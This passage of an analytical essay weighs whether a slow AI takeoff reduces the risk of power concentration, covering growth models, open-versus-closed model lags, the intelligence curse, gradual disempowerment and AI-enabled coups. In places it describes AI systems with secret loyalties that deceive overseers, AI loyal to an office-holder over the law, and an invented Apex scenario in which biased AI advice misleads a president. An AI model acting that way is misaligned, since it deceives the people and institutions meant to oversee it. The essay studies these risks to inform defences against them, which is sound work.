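In the same model, suppose the accelerating takeoff is stretched over twice as many years, but the leader's head start in months stays the same. Relative to the takeoff, the head start is now 0.25 instead of 0.5. When the follower reaches the stage that used to be t = 4, the leader is about 8 times as large, compared with 70 times in the faster takeoff. If the head start in months also doubles, the slower takeoff doesn't reduce the leader's relative size advantage.

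Even a constant head start leads to dominance only if growth keeps accelerating for long enough and the leader uses its advantage before growth slows, because the follower catches up once both economies approach the same technological limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leader might make a temporary advantage permanent by securing scarce minerals and sites for power generation, filing patents on a huge scale, or shaping regulations in its own favor.

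### Could one country or company outgrow the rest of the world?

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines these conditions. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, which presents its conclusions as tentative. The essay supposes that AI and robots can do all work, so a country can invest its output in more AI and robots, which produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect growth to accelerate significantly.

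In its simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so a larger country stays a fixed number of years ahead of a smaller one, and the ratio of their outputs grows. Suppose one country starts out twice as large as another and would reach infinite output in year 10, while the smaller one would do so in year 20. The larger country would be three times the size of the smaller one in year 5 and eleven times its size in year 9. Real growth would run into physical limits before output became infinite.

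Whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world depends partly on trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world combined. Forethought thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

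No country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced computer chips, so a sudden end to trade would be expensive for everyone. Forethought doubts that this would protect the rest of the world. If output doubles every year or faster, the leading country might accept a brief loss in exchange for lasting dominance, or threaten to cut off trade to get terms that preserve its lead.

The spread of technology can narrow a leader's advantage, because countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. AI might strengthen this tendency. An American AI system would be most valuable if it could direct workers and machines worldwide, including in German factories, and competing American companies would want to sell that service. German engineers could then study the new robots installed in those factories.

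To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is the most likely to make that effort, by extending today's export controls on chips. A group that had already seized power in the leading country might also attempt it.

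A reply in the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks may become much rarer once AI systems have replaced a project's human staff. No employee would know the important secrets, and no human spy could join the team. Even a small country could then outgrow the world if it began its intelligence explosion years, or perhaps only months, before others, as long as other countries didn't attack it or impose a severe trade embargo. In the formula for time leads, rarer leaks would mean that discoveries stay secret for longer just as progress is fastest.

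Imitation is not always quick even when progress is slow. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, notes that Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. A country can therefore fall further behind despite two centuries of trade and published science. But Mali was never a close competitor of Britain, so the example does not show that a leader can pull away from its nearest rivals.

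*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models when leads grow and when they fade. The model has a leading and a following bloc, which differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead. In about half of 4,000 simulations with different assumptions, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the blocs converged.

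Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included what Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion, in which a technology gap speeds up its own growth. That figure partly reflects his inputs, because he drew the relevant parameter evenly from a range in which about five-eighths of the values produce such an explosion. On that basis, roughly 78% of the runs with an explosion reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of those without one. His reasoning for the top of the range also assumes that only the leader automates its AI research. If both blocs automated theirs, the follower might stay a fixed time behind or catch up.

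The simulations also suggest that followers are more likely to recover without such an explosion. Sytsma let the follower's side respond by slowing the leader's research and limiting its hardware once the leader's income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, these measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without an explosion and 6% of those with one. Even with an explosion, the gap took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold, so the results concern economic dominance rather than a military lead exploited within months.

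Outgrowing the rest of the world would be harder for a company than for a country. Forethought calculates that a company with $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital would need nine doublings to exceed the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. If its monopoly on advanced AI lasted nine more months, its capital would have to double every month. Forethought originally expected each doubling to take about a year, so nine would take about nine years. It later judged faster doubling more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first, but the company would still have to avoid government intervention throughout. A sudden jump in AI capability would not by itself eliminate the time needed to grow, which depends on how fast industry can expand.

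### How far apart developers are now

The best public evidence on how quickly rivals catch up comes from comparing closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, scores models on an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

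The lag between open-weight and closed models is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model for cyber tasks, performed at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. On a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, the lag was about 7 months.

These figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level open models have now, not how long open models will need to reach today's frontier. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60. If progress slows, open models could take much longer than 3.4 months to get from 51 to 60.

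Test scores may also make the models look closer than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. It also predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will have trouble getting funding, possibly before the end of 2026, which would affect their models three to nine months later. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues are more impressed by recent progress. They think GLM 5.3 and another open model, Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

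On Epoch's general index, the best released open-weight models have trailed the leading released model by about four months on average. The leader's nearest rival is at least as advanced as the best open-weight developer, so the leader's margin among released models has averaged no more than that. Four months is close to the bottom of Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years. A four-month lead would equal 30 years of industrial-era progress only if AI progress were about 90 times as fast.

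However, release dates can overstate or understate a company's lead. Suppose one company finishes a model in January, uses it privately for research and releases it in June, and a competitor releases an equally good model in August. The public lag is two months. If the competitor finished its model in July, the real lag was six months. If it finished in February, the real lag was one month. A company that stopped releasing its best systems would seem to fall behind even if its lead were growing.

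Today's lag also depends on AI companies publishing research and selling access to their models. Forethought notes that OpenAI's announcement of o1 made it much easier for others to reproduce similar systems, and that customers can train their own models on the output of the ones they pay for. If the leader stopped announcing and selling its best systems, these ways of catching up would disappear. Today's four-month lag therefore cannot show how long the lag would be if the leader tried to keep its discoveries secret.

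### Companies, states and the cause of a slow takeoff

A slower takeoff probably makes a decisive lead less likely, and the argument is stronger for companies than for states. A company that hid its best work for five years would have to retain its investors while competitors sold their products, stop its staff from leaving, and prevent its government from taking control of it. A great power can pay for research out of taxes, make it a crime to reveal the results, and restrict exports. A long takeoff gives its rivals more time to catch up but also gives the state more time to set up these controls.

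Whether a slower takeoff makes a decisive lead less likely depends on why it is slow. If AI research turns out to be difficult for everyone, laboratories may remain about as many months apart as they are now, and those months will matter less because less progress happens in each. If progress is slow because each advance requires enormous data centres and new power stations, rivals may need years to build what the leader already has. The leader's head start would then lengthen along with the takeoff, and in the growth model a slower takeoff would offer little protection.

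The size of the reduction is much less certain than its direction. Kokotajlo's 30% estimate applied to a takeoff he considered soft, and it rested partly on the step he later withdrew. He gave no matching estimate for a fast takeoff. A four-month lag would cover two-thirds of a six-month takeoff but only a fifteenth of a five-year one. To calculate how much this changes the risk, a forecaster would also have to estimate how much of the important research the leader does and how long it can keep the results secret.

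## How power can concentrate without a decisive lead

If a slow takeoff keeps rivals close together, power can concentrate only by routes that don't require a large lead. Writers on the subject describe several. Some need years of elections, appointments or changing habits, while others follow from automation and would operate at any takeoff speed. Routes that work equally well in a fast or slow takeoff add to the total risk, but they don't offset any reduction in risk that comes from a slower takeoff.

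### Labour, taxes and the intelligence curse

Some states rich in oil or diamonds neglect their citizens because their money comes from selling the resource rather than taxing people's work. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, would put powerful companies and governments in a similar position. In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago compares AGI to coal or oil, arguing that only very wealthy actors can develop it and that a few of them, mainly AI laboratories, will control it.

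Companies first stop hiring junior staff and later lay off the levels above them, a sequence Drago and Laine call pyramid replacement. Income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of AI systems and other capital. Governments then raise more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so they lose less revenue when the population is badly educated or unhealthy. Workers also can no longer pressure employers by striking, because an employer without human staff doesn't need them to come back.

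In her interview on 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gives rough figures for the share of government revenue that comes from oil: 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If each government neglected its schools and hospitals so badly that its revenue from the rest of the economy halved, Norway would lose 35% of its total revenue, a Gulf state 15% and Equatorial Guinea 5%.

Norway is nonetheless a healthy democracy. It had strong institutions before it had oil, and it depends on oil less than the others do, so we can't tell from its example whether the institutions or the lower dependence protected it. Hadshar expects that nearly all government revenue will eventually come from AI, one way or another, which would make every country more dependent on a single source of revenue than Equatorial Guinea is.

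Hadshar's interviewer objected that retired and unemployed people keep the vote although they produce little. Hadshar agreed that values matter, and she doesn't expect the United States to abolish voting. But she pointed out that most people don't live in democracies, and that beliefs about who deserves a say could change quickly once AI writes much of what people read. Pensioners are also protected indirectly because their government needs taxes from workers, and full automation would remove that protection too.

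None of this requires a decisive lead. Ten equally advanced companies competing on price would replace workers at least as quickly as one company would. The intelligence curse explains how most people lose the means to resist, but not who gains. If millions of small savers owned the AI companies, income could shift from wages to profits without going mostly to a few people.

Automation erodes workers' leverage at any takeoff speed. If AI capabilities take off in six months but industry needs ten years to adopt them, workers lose their leverage over those ten years. They might gain some first. Hadshar thinks manual work could become more valuable for a while if AI replaces office workers before robots replace builders, and people could use that period to strengthen their institutions.

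### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from workers to everyone an institution depends on. People steer governments and markets deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because these institutions cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever lacked it.

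A government risks a mutiny if it mistreats the population from which it recruits its soldiers, and individual soldiers can refuse an order. Officials and judges also use their own judgment when they apply the law. If AI systems replace these people, the government can harm more of the population before anyone inside the state stops it. Citizens may also struggle to challenge laws that AI systems draft and interpret if the laws become too complicated to follow without an AI's help.

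Power can concentrate without anyone planning it. A company whose managers check every decision loses business to one that lets its AI decide, and a state automates its defences because it expects its neighbour to do the same. The early results may be popular. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of *relative disempowerment*, in which crime falls, public services improve and people grow richer while losing influence. *Absolute disempowerment* might follow, with people struggling to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI systems outbid them.

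Much of the pressure to automate comes from close competition, so this mechanism doesn't need a decisive lead and might weaken under one. A company two weeks ahead may feel that it can't keep human supervisors who slow it down, while a company three years ahead can. A slower takeoff keeps rivals close, so it could increase the pressure to remove people from decisions.

A faster takeoff would make the same mechanism worse in another way. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may develop faster than regulators can respond, and that societies need time to learn how to handle a new technology, as they slowly did with spam and addictive social media. The mechanism can work in a slow takeoff but doesn't require one, and it is unclear which speed would favor it more.

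### Wealth and political influence

Rich people already pay for campaigns and lobbyists, but they have trouble turning very large sums into useful work. According to Hadshar's interview, this is partly because people have particular skills, refuse some tasks, become hard to manage in large numbers, and take a long time to raise and train. With AI, money buys computing power to run more copies of a system that is already trained.

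Large undertakings take enormous amounts of labour. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. She imagines AI lobbying that tailors its approach to each member of the US Congress, with offers of money and help with re-election. A team of 50 for each of the 535 members would take 26,750 people today. A company with enough chips could run those teams as software, with no employees to object or talk to a newspaper.

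The company doesn't need better AI than its rivals to do this. If two companies use the same model and one has 100 times as many chips, it can run about 100 times as many copies. Unequal wealth can therefore produce very unequal political effort even when rivals have equally good AI. Hadshar expects sizeable gaps in capability between developers even without a massive intelligence explosion, and these would add to the inequality. But she thinks a company or country would need quite a big explosion to outgrow the rest of the world, so that route depends on a lead.

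Of the mechanisms here, buying influence depends most on how long the takeoff lasts. Donors have to wait for elections to get friendly legislators and for vacancies to get friendly judges. A ten-year takeoff includes five elections to the US House of Representatives, while a six-month one may include none. But Hadshar points out that progress could also be so fast that elections come too rarely to restrain anyone. A rich company could then ignore politicians instead of winning them over. A slow takeoff helps people who buy influence through existing institutions, though wealth could also matter in a fast one.

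### Secrecy and biased advice

Almost nobody wants extreme power concentration, so people who understood that it was happening would have good reason to stop it. Hadshar calls the loss of this understanding *epistemic interference*. The term covers both deliberate deception and changes that nobody intends, such as progress too fast for people to follow.

Secrecy does not depend on a lead or a slow takeoff. Companies and governments have reasons to hide what their AI can do. Some of these reasons are legitimate, since publishing details may help criminals or foreign rivals. Biased advice takes longer to have an effect, because people first have to start relying on AI systems to tell them what is going on, and the systems then have to favor their makers subtly enough not to put users off.

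One objection is that the public gets most of its news from established outlets and doesn't trust AI. Hadshar replies that habits will change as the volume of information grows. She also worries about journalists and judges, who are important checks on power and may need AI to get through their material too. She concedes that extremely biased systems might do little damage because people would stop using them, but a slight bias could be more dangerous.

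An invented scenario in her profile shows how influence and bias might work together. In 2029, a company called Apex automates AI research, and its competitors follow within months. The US government, worried about China, merges all American AI development under a council. Apex uses its early lead to obtain three of the nine seats, and it supplies the council's software. Three years later the president tries to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict a collapse if he goes ahead, so he drops the plan. By 2035, systems the executives control draft and evaluate most proposals.

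No actor has a decisive lead when this story begins, and nobody stages a coup, but Apex's smaller lead still matters. Apex gets its seats because of that lead, and the bias later goes unnoticed because less advanced models can't detect that the council's systems favor Apex. If several independent companies had supplied equally good models, the president could have asked for a second opinion.

Rapid change makes events harder to understand, so a fast takeoff strengthens that part of the mechanism. Dependence on AI advisers, however, builds up over years. Hadshar doubts that epistemic interference would produce extreme concentration of power by itself, but it could still matter early on. In *New 80k problem profile*, she suggests that a society that can no longer understand events will probably lose the other contests too.

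### Three risk factors for coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, discusses three risk factors for sudden coups. The factors depend on a lead to different degrees.

In the simplest case, AI systems are loyal to an office-holder personally instead of to the law. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants today, and these people can refuse. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obey him, and justify this by citing his legal position as commander of the armed forces. As in any coup that uses the state's own AI, he would need no lead. Forethought expects such plans to meet resistance, but it worries that a war or another emergency would weaken scrutiny. It also notes that designers may struggle to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about what the law requires.

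An AI system can also have a *secret loyalty*, meaning it appears to serve an institution but advances somebody else's interests. A lead makes this loyalty easier to hide. Inspectors with weaker AI than the developer may fail to notice it, and a government with only one capable supplier may have to rely on that supplier to check its own work. Several companies of similar ability could inspect one another's systems, but they might still miss a secret loyalty if the company being inspected gave them too little access to its training data.

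With *exclusive access*, a few people can use AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy, persuasion or hacking. This can happen even if no company leads the others. Five equally advanced companies could each reserve their best systems for a handful of executives, who would then have better AI than the public and perhaps the legislature. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher if there is only one frontier project, but still serious if there are several.

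Loyalty to an office-holder and secret loyalties become most dangerous once the government and the army use AI widely. A very fast takeoff might end before then, whereas a slow one leaves time both for wide adoption and for testing the systems properly. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar worries less about the average pace of military adoption than about a long delay that ends in a rush, since an army that has bought little AI will have had little practice vetting it.

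| Mechanism | Does it need an actor far ahead of the rest? | How it relates to takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers lose bargaining power | No | Follows automation at any speed |
| Institutions stop needing people | No, and close rivals add to the pressure | Follows automation and tolerates slowness |
| Wealth buys influence | No, but it needs unequal wealth | A slow takeoff helps |
| Biased advice | No, though a gap hides the bias | Needs time for people to become dependent |
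| Secrecy and confusion | No | Rapid change makes them worse |
| AI loyal to office-holders | No | Needs time for deployment |
| Secret loyalties | No, but a lead helps | Need time for deployment |
| Exclusive access | Yes, over those who could resist | A fast takeoff helps |

Nobody has measured these relationships, so the last column is a judgment based on how each mechanism works. The best candidates for substitution seem to be bought influence, biased advice and AI loyal to office-holders. By contrast, if the loss of workers' bargaining power added 5 percentage points to the risk of gradual capture at both speeds, the totals in the original invented example would rise from 25% and 22% to 30% and 27%. The offset ratio would remain 0.81 because the difference between fast and slow would not change.

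The danger that automation will weaken workers can seem to belong to slow takeoffs because of the period a forecast covers. A forecast that stops at the end of takeoff includes six months of automation if takeoff is fast and perhaps ten years if it is slow. A forecast that covers thirty years in both cases includes enough time for the economy to automate either way, and much of the apparent substitution of one route to concentrated power for another disappears.

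### Do economies of scale need a capability gap?

Companies stop growing partly because large workforces are hard to coordinate. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might need to coordinate, and 100 employees form 4,950. Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AGI would remove much of this limit. Human employees hide information, pursue their own careers and need supervision, whereas copies of one AI system that all serve the chief executive could share what they know.

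There would then be less to offset the advantages of size, such as spreading fixed costs over more customers. Wei Dai saw no efficiency reason why a single AGI shouldn't run an entire economy. A country might therefore nationalise its industries and place them all under one system, perhaps controlled by a supreme leader, to outcompete countries that refused to do so. He said people leave this possibility out when they picture a slow takeoff.

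Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that laws already stop companies from gaining too much power and that he saw no strong reason for this to change. He was more worried about a government its voters no longer controlled. Wei Dai answered that countries limit monopolies partly because monopolies make their economies less efficient. If AI caused monopolies to make economies more efficient, he argued, countries that kept the limits would fall behind. He recalled that many people in the West favored central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs. He admitted that the example is also a warning against predicting the future from economic theory.

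In a discussion under *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar doubts that a single system would outperform a collection of specialised ones, since it might be less inventive and one fault could affect everything at once. She also thinks economies of scale lead to extreme concentration only when combined with a large capability gap. If many countries have similar AI and all discover that one system should run everything, she sees no reason why any one country would come to dominate.

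Her reply works better between countries than within them. If 50 countries each put their economy under one AI system that answered to one ruler, 50 people would control most of the world's production, even if no country had gained on the others. That matters to anyone who worries about unchecked rule by dozens or hundreds of people, not only by a single world dictator. Even between countries, equally capable AI may not bring equal gains. If doubling an economy's resources more than doubled its output, the largest countries would benefit most.

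Economies of scale could concentrate power inside countries without a capability gap, provided that governments allow or arrange mergers. Given Shah's objection, the outcome depends on politics. A slow takeoff would give companies more time to merge and governments more chances to approve or block the mergers.

### When nobody holds the power

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues also consider the possibility that power passes to AI systems, which would be a separate outcome from its concentration in a small group of humans.

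Formal authority and actual power may be hard to tell apart in practice. A chief executive might be allowed to overrule her company's AI, but if she did, a competitor that followed its own AI would take her customers, and her board would replace her within the year. She would have authority on paper but very little power. If her company had no serious competitors, she could overrule the system whenever she liked. A monopoly therefore allows someone to be in charge, which strong competition tends to prevent.

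Governments probably leave more room for personal power than competitive markets do. Automated officials under a leader's control do not form factions or refuse orders on principle. Competition with foreign rivals may force a president to follow his AI's advice on defence, but it gives him no reason to hold the next election. Automation could therefore leave company directors with little freedom while giving a head of state more than any predecessor had.

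An estimate of concentrated power should count only cases where a small group can still give the orders. Suppose there is a 30% chance that most people gradually lose their influence, and that in a third of those cases a few people can still overrule the AI systems. The estimate should then include only 10 percentage points. The outcomes that make up the other 20 points may be just as bad for most of humanity, but including them would exaggerate the risk of capture by humans. It would also overstate the offset ratio if those outcomes arose mostly in slow takeoffs.

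### What could keep power spread out

Hadshar also gives several reasons why power might remain distributed. AI might never become good enough at persuasion or AI research to transform politics. People might deploy fewer AI systems because they distrust them, and someone plotting to seize power might fear that the systems would turn on him. Many powerful people today would lose from further concentration and have the means to resist it.

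Competition between AI companies would also help in some respects, by lowering prices and giving ordinary users good AI. More companies could compete if developers came to rely less on expensive training and more on computing power used while a model is running. But competition doesn't protect wages once AI can do people's work for less, and it strengthens the pressure to automate that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

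Open-weight models are most useful against biased advice and exclusive access. A journalist who doubts one company's system can ask the same question of a model that the company doesn't control. Open-weight models help less with unequal wealth, because anyone who downloads one still needs chips to run it. A billionaire may be able to run far more copies of the same model than a local newspaper can.

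The best systems may also be too dangerous to release to the public. In that case, Forethought recommends that developers share them with several independent groups, and Hadshar suggests Congress and auditors as examples. This could prevent a few executives from having far better advice than the people who are supposed to oversee them, even if most citizens never used these systems.

Some redistribution is likely, and Hadshar expects it. A generous universal income would prevent poverty, at least in the countries that paid it, but people who lived on it would have no labour to withhold if the government cut it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. People would come to depend on the state for income at the same time as the state stopped depending on them for taxes. Shares in AI companies might be harder to take away than an annual payment, although a government that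 no longer needed its citizens could change the law on shares too.

A broader criticism is that accounts of gradual decline leave out the people who would fight it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it. He takes history to suggest that societies notice what a technology is doing to them, argue about it and organise. People may react to the effects they expect from AI long before those effects occur, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money.

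This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competitors will displace those who resist, but that is less convincing if whole countries revolt at once. Jedlička expects major social conflict, after which events could reverse or take a sudden turn, but he does not claim that resistance must succeed. A wave of strikes before automation is complete might win workers a lasting share in AI companies, or it might give a government an excuse to replace those workers sooner.

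## Who gains from extra time: those gathering power or those resisting?

Organising resistance takes time, and so does gradual capture. Voters have to notice that they are losing influence, find allies and win an election. A group gathering power has to fill offices, buy influence and make others dependent on it. The substitution argument depends on this group making better use of the extra years of a slow takeoff than those resisting it. If it doesn't, a slower takeoff could lower the risk of a decisive lead more than it raises the risk of gradual capture.

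A longer takeoff contains more years in which capture could happen, but the total risk also depends on the years after takeoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small group in a world with advanced AI has a 2% chance each year of completing a gradual capture. If takeoff lasts six months and the yearly chance stays the same afterwards, the chance over thirty years is about 45%. Now suppose takeoff lasts ten years, with the same 2% yearly chance. If legislators use that decade to pass laws that cut the later chance to 1% a year, the thirty-year total falls to 33%. If officials use it to weaken the courts, and the later chance rises to 3% a year, the total is 56%.

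So a slow takeoff could raise or lower the risk of gradual capture even if each year of it were as dangerous as a year after a fast one. Much depends on the condition of courts, legislatures and the press when the slow takeoff ends.

### What each side can do with the years

With more time, people can respond to early abuses before worse ones occur. A scandal over one police force's use of AI, for example, gives legislators a reason to regulate how other forces use it. Voters get more chances to remove a government, and parties or companies that each fear being shut out have time to form an alliance. As models become cheaper, journalists and opposition groups get access to them too.

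Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people overstate the dangers of AI, has made a similar argument about catastrophic risks in general. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments from a popular podcast into their premises. In their breakdown, LeCun assumes that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive advantage for long, and that countermeasures follow each new technology. He expects people to have personal AI assistants that are at least as capable as any system trying to persuade them and that would block manipulation the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

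This kind of filter works best against people who don't control the assistant. It would do little against a company that supplied the assistant and biased its advice, or a government that could order the company to do so. LeCun's argument therefore depends on people having a choice of suppliers, which a long takeoff might widen or narrow.

Koçak and colleagues also compared LeCun's reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people can never guarantee control of superintelligent AI. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Recovery is also central to gradual capture, because extra time won't help resisters much if they can't undo what has already happened.

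People gathering power also benefit from time. Each friendly judge makes the next questionable appointment easier to defend in court. A measure that would cause outrage today may seem ordinary to voters who have lived with several smaller ones. Dependence on AI also grows. In the first year after a ministry buys AI to draft its regulations, experienced officials can check the drafts. Ten years later, many of them have retired, and a new government that distrusts the system may have nobody who can do the work without it.

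Elected leaders in dozens of countries have tried to gather power gradually, and their record gives some idea of whether extra time helps them or their opponents more.

### From coups to erosion by elected leaders

Political scientists call the weakening of democratic institutions by people in the state *democratic backsliding*. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) found that its most dramatic forms had become rarer since the Cold War. Coups against democracies were much less common than in the 1960s. Elected leaders suspended the constitution outright in five countries during the 1990s (Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti) but in only one, Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Reports of open fraud on election day had also declined.

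Other forms were becoming more common, including what Bermeo calls *executive aggrandizement*. An elected leader weakens the checks on his power one at a time and by legal means, often with a referendum or a majority in the legislature. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party passed more than 500 laws in its first two years in office. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the body that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

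Bermeo explains why such changes are hard to resist. Few people will protest over the membership of an electoral commission. Packing a court is easier to present as a threat, but a leader can dismiss objecting judges and journalists as special interests. Because no single event makes the danger obvious, different groups resist different measures and seldom act together.

But slowness may not be the main reason these leaders succeed. Bermeo notes that aggrandizement happens where a majority already supports the leader and the opposition is weak and divided. Rafael Correa won 82% support for a new constitutional assembly in Ecuador in 2007. A leader that popular might have succeeded even if he had moved quickly. Past resistance can also encourage leaders to consolidate power. Critical media, protesters, legislators and judges had helped force Correa's three elected predecessors out of office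 early, and Bermeo describes his policies as a predictable reaction to that history.

She still preferred the newer pattern to the old one. She argued that opponents can regain power as long as some real electoral competition remains. She pointed to late 2015, when the opposition in Venezuela won a supermajority in the legislature and Correa announced that he would not run again in Ecuador.

Only one of these examples, Ecuador, has held up. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) score countries for V-Dem, a research project, using ratings by thousands of experts. They place Venezuela among the least democratic countries in the world and describe Turkey as a stable autocracy. They still classify Ecuador as a democracy, although they are watching it for signs of decline.

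### How often people reverse the damage

The V-Dem Institute's *U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience* (2025) examines what happens after a democracy begins to decline. Of the 49 episodes since 1994 whose outcome was known in 2023, 41 ended in autocracy. In the other eight, people stopped the decline before democracy broke down. But 54% of the countries that became autocracies soon recovered, so democracy survived or returned in roughly 30 of the 49 episodes.

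In successful recoveries, people halted the decline within four years of its start, on average, and reversed it within six, or about one electoral cycle. Among democracies that broke down, none had regained its earlier level if the decline had lasted more than ten years, except possibly Bolivia, which Nord and colleagues now count as a recovery.

These figures fit the view that resisters do best early and that incumbents entrench themselves later. But the leaders who lost power within six years may have been weaker from the start. The V-Dem Institute finds that leaders who failed to dismantle democracy had often mismanaged the economy or been involved in serious corruption. Early resistance might therefore look more effective than it is, because more capable autocrats are more likely to last ten years.

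Nord and colleagues counted 44 countries that were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025. Of these, 28 had been democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those had already become autocracies. Only 18 countries were becoming more democratic, and ten of those were recovering from an earlier decline. Elections were the turning point in several of them, including Brazil in 2022, Poland and Guatemala in 2023, and Botswana and Mauritius in 2024.

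Recoveries can fail too. Zambia became a democracy again in 2022, but the new government also attacked rights and institutions, and by 2025 the country was an autocracy again. The number of countries where democracy is declining has fallen from a record 50 in 2021, but partly because the rulers of Russia and Turkey had already established stable autocracies.

If the same timing applied to AI, a five-year takeoff would be long enough for about one round of successful resistance, while a fifteen-year takeoff would be long enough for an early capture to become almost permanent. But the V-Dem Institute measures time from when a leader begins to weaken democracy, which may not be when takeoff begins. A president who starts in the eighth year of a ten-year takeoff leaves his opponents two years before it ends.

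Legal erosion can also be fast. The United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025 on V-Dem's liberal democracy scale, which runs from 0 to 1. According to Nord and colleagues, a fall of this size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India. They attribute the US decline mainly to the concentration of power in the presidency, a weak Congress, and pressure on the media and critics. The US score for elections remained high because it still reflected the free and fair election of 2024.

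Since 2000, only six one-year falls have been larger than the American fall in 2025. Five followed military coups, and one followed a seizure of power by Tunisia's elected president. If an elected government can weaken checks nearly as fast as a coup can, much of a gradual capture might happen within a takeoff of one or two years. A slow takeoff would then add less risk, and the offset ratio would be lower.

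### Displacement or two separate trends?

The changes Bermeo describes could be displacement, in which people who find one route to power blocked turn to another. Or coups and erosion may have changed for unrelated reasons. The table's first two rows come from Bermeo and the last from Nord and colleagues.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies whose elected leader suspended the constitution | 5 in the 1990s | 1 from 2000 to 2013 |
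| Share of successful coups whose leaders promised new elections | 35% before 1990 | 85% afterwards |
| Countries becoming less democratic | 12 in 2005 | 44 in 2025 |

There is some evidence of displacement, in which the same kinds of people respond to a barrier by changing their methods. Donors began to cut aid to governments that came to power through coups, and Bermeo cites strong evidence that this reduced the number of coups. She thinks most of the remaining plotters promise elections to avoid or soften these penalties. Some researchers similarly argue that better election monitoring led politicians to replace open fraud with subtler methods, such as keeping rivals off the ballot, but Bermeo notes that another political scientist, Judith Kelley, rejects this explanation.

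It is harder to show that a decline in military coups caused the rise in erosion by elected leaders, because officers who give up on coups don't usually become elected presidents. Displacement is more plausible for presidents who might once have suspended the constitution in a single day and now dismantle it over several years. The fall in such suspensions by presidents from five to one is consistent with this, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

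The spread of democracy is a simpler explanation. The V-Dem Institute counts 35 episodes of decline in democracies from 1900 to 1993 and 64 in the thirty years after that. Such an increase could happen even if nobody switched methods, because more elected governments mean more elected leaders who could weaken the checks on their power.

The recent coups in Africa allow a rough test of whether coups and erosion are mainly substitutes. If they were, erosion should have decreased when coups returned. Between 2020 and 2023, soldiers carried out at least eight successful coups in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. Yet the number of countries becoming less democratic reached a record in 2021 and was still 44 in 2025. Some of the coups add to that count, but excluding Burkina Faso, Guinea, Mali and Niger still leaves 40 countries, more than three times the 2005 total.

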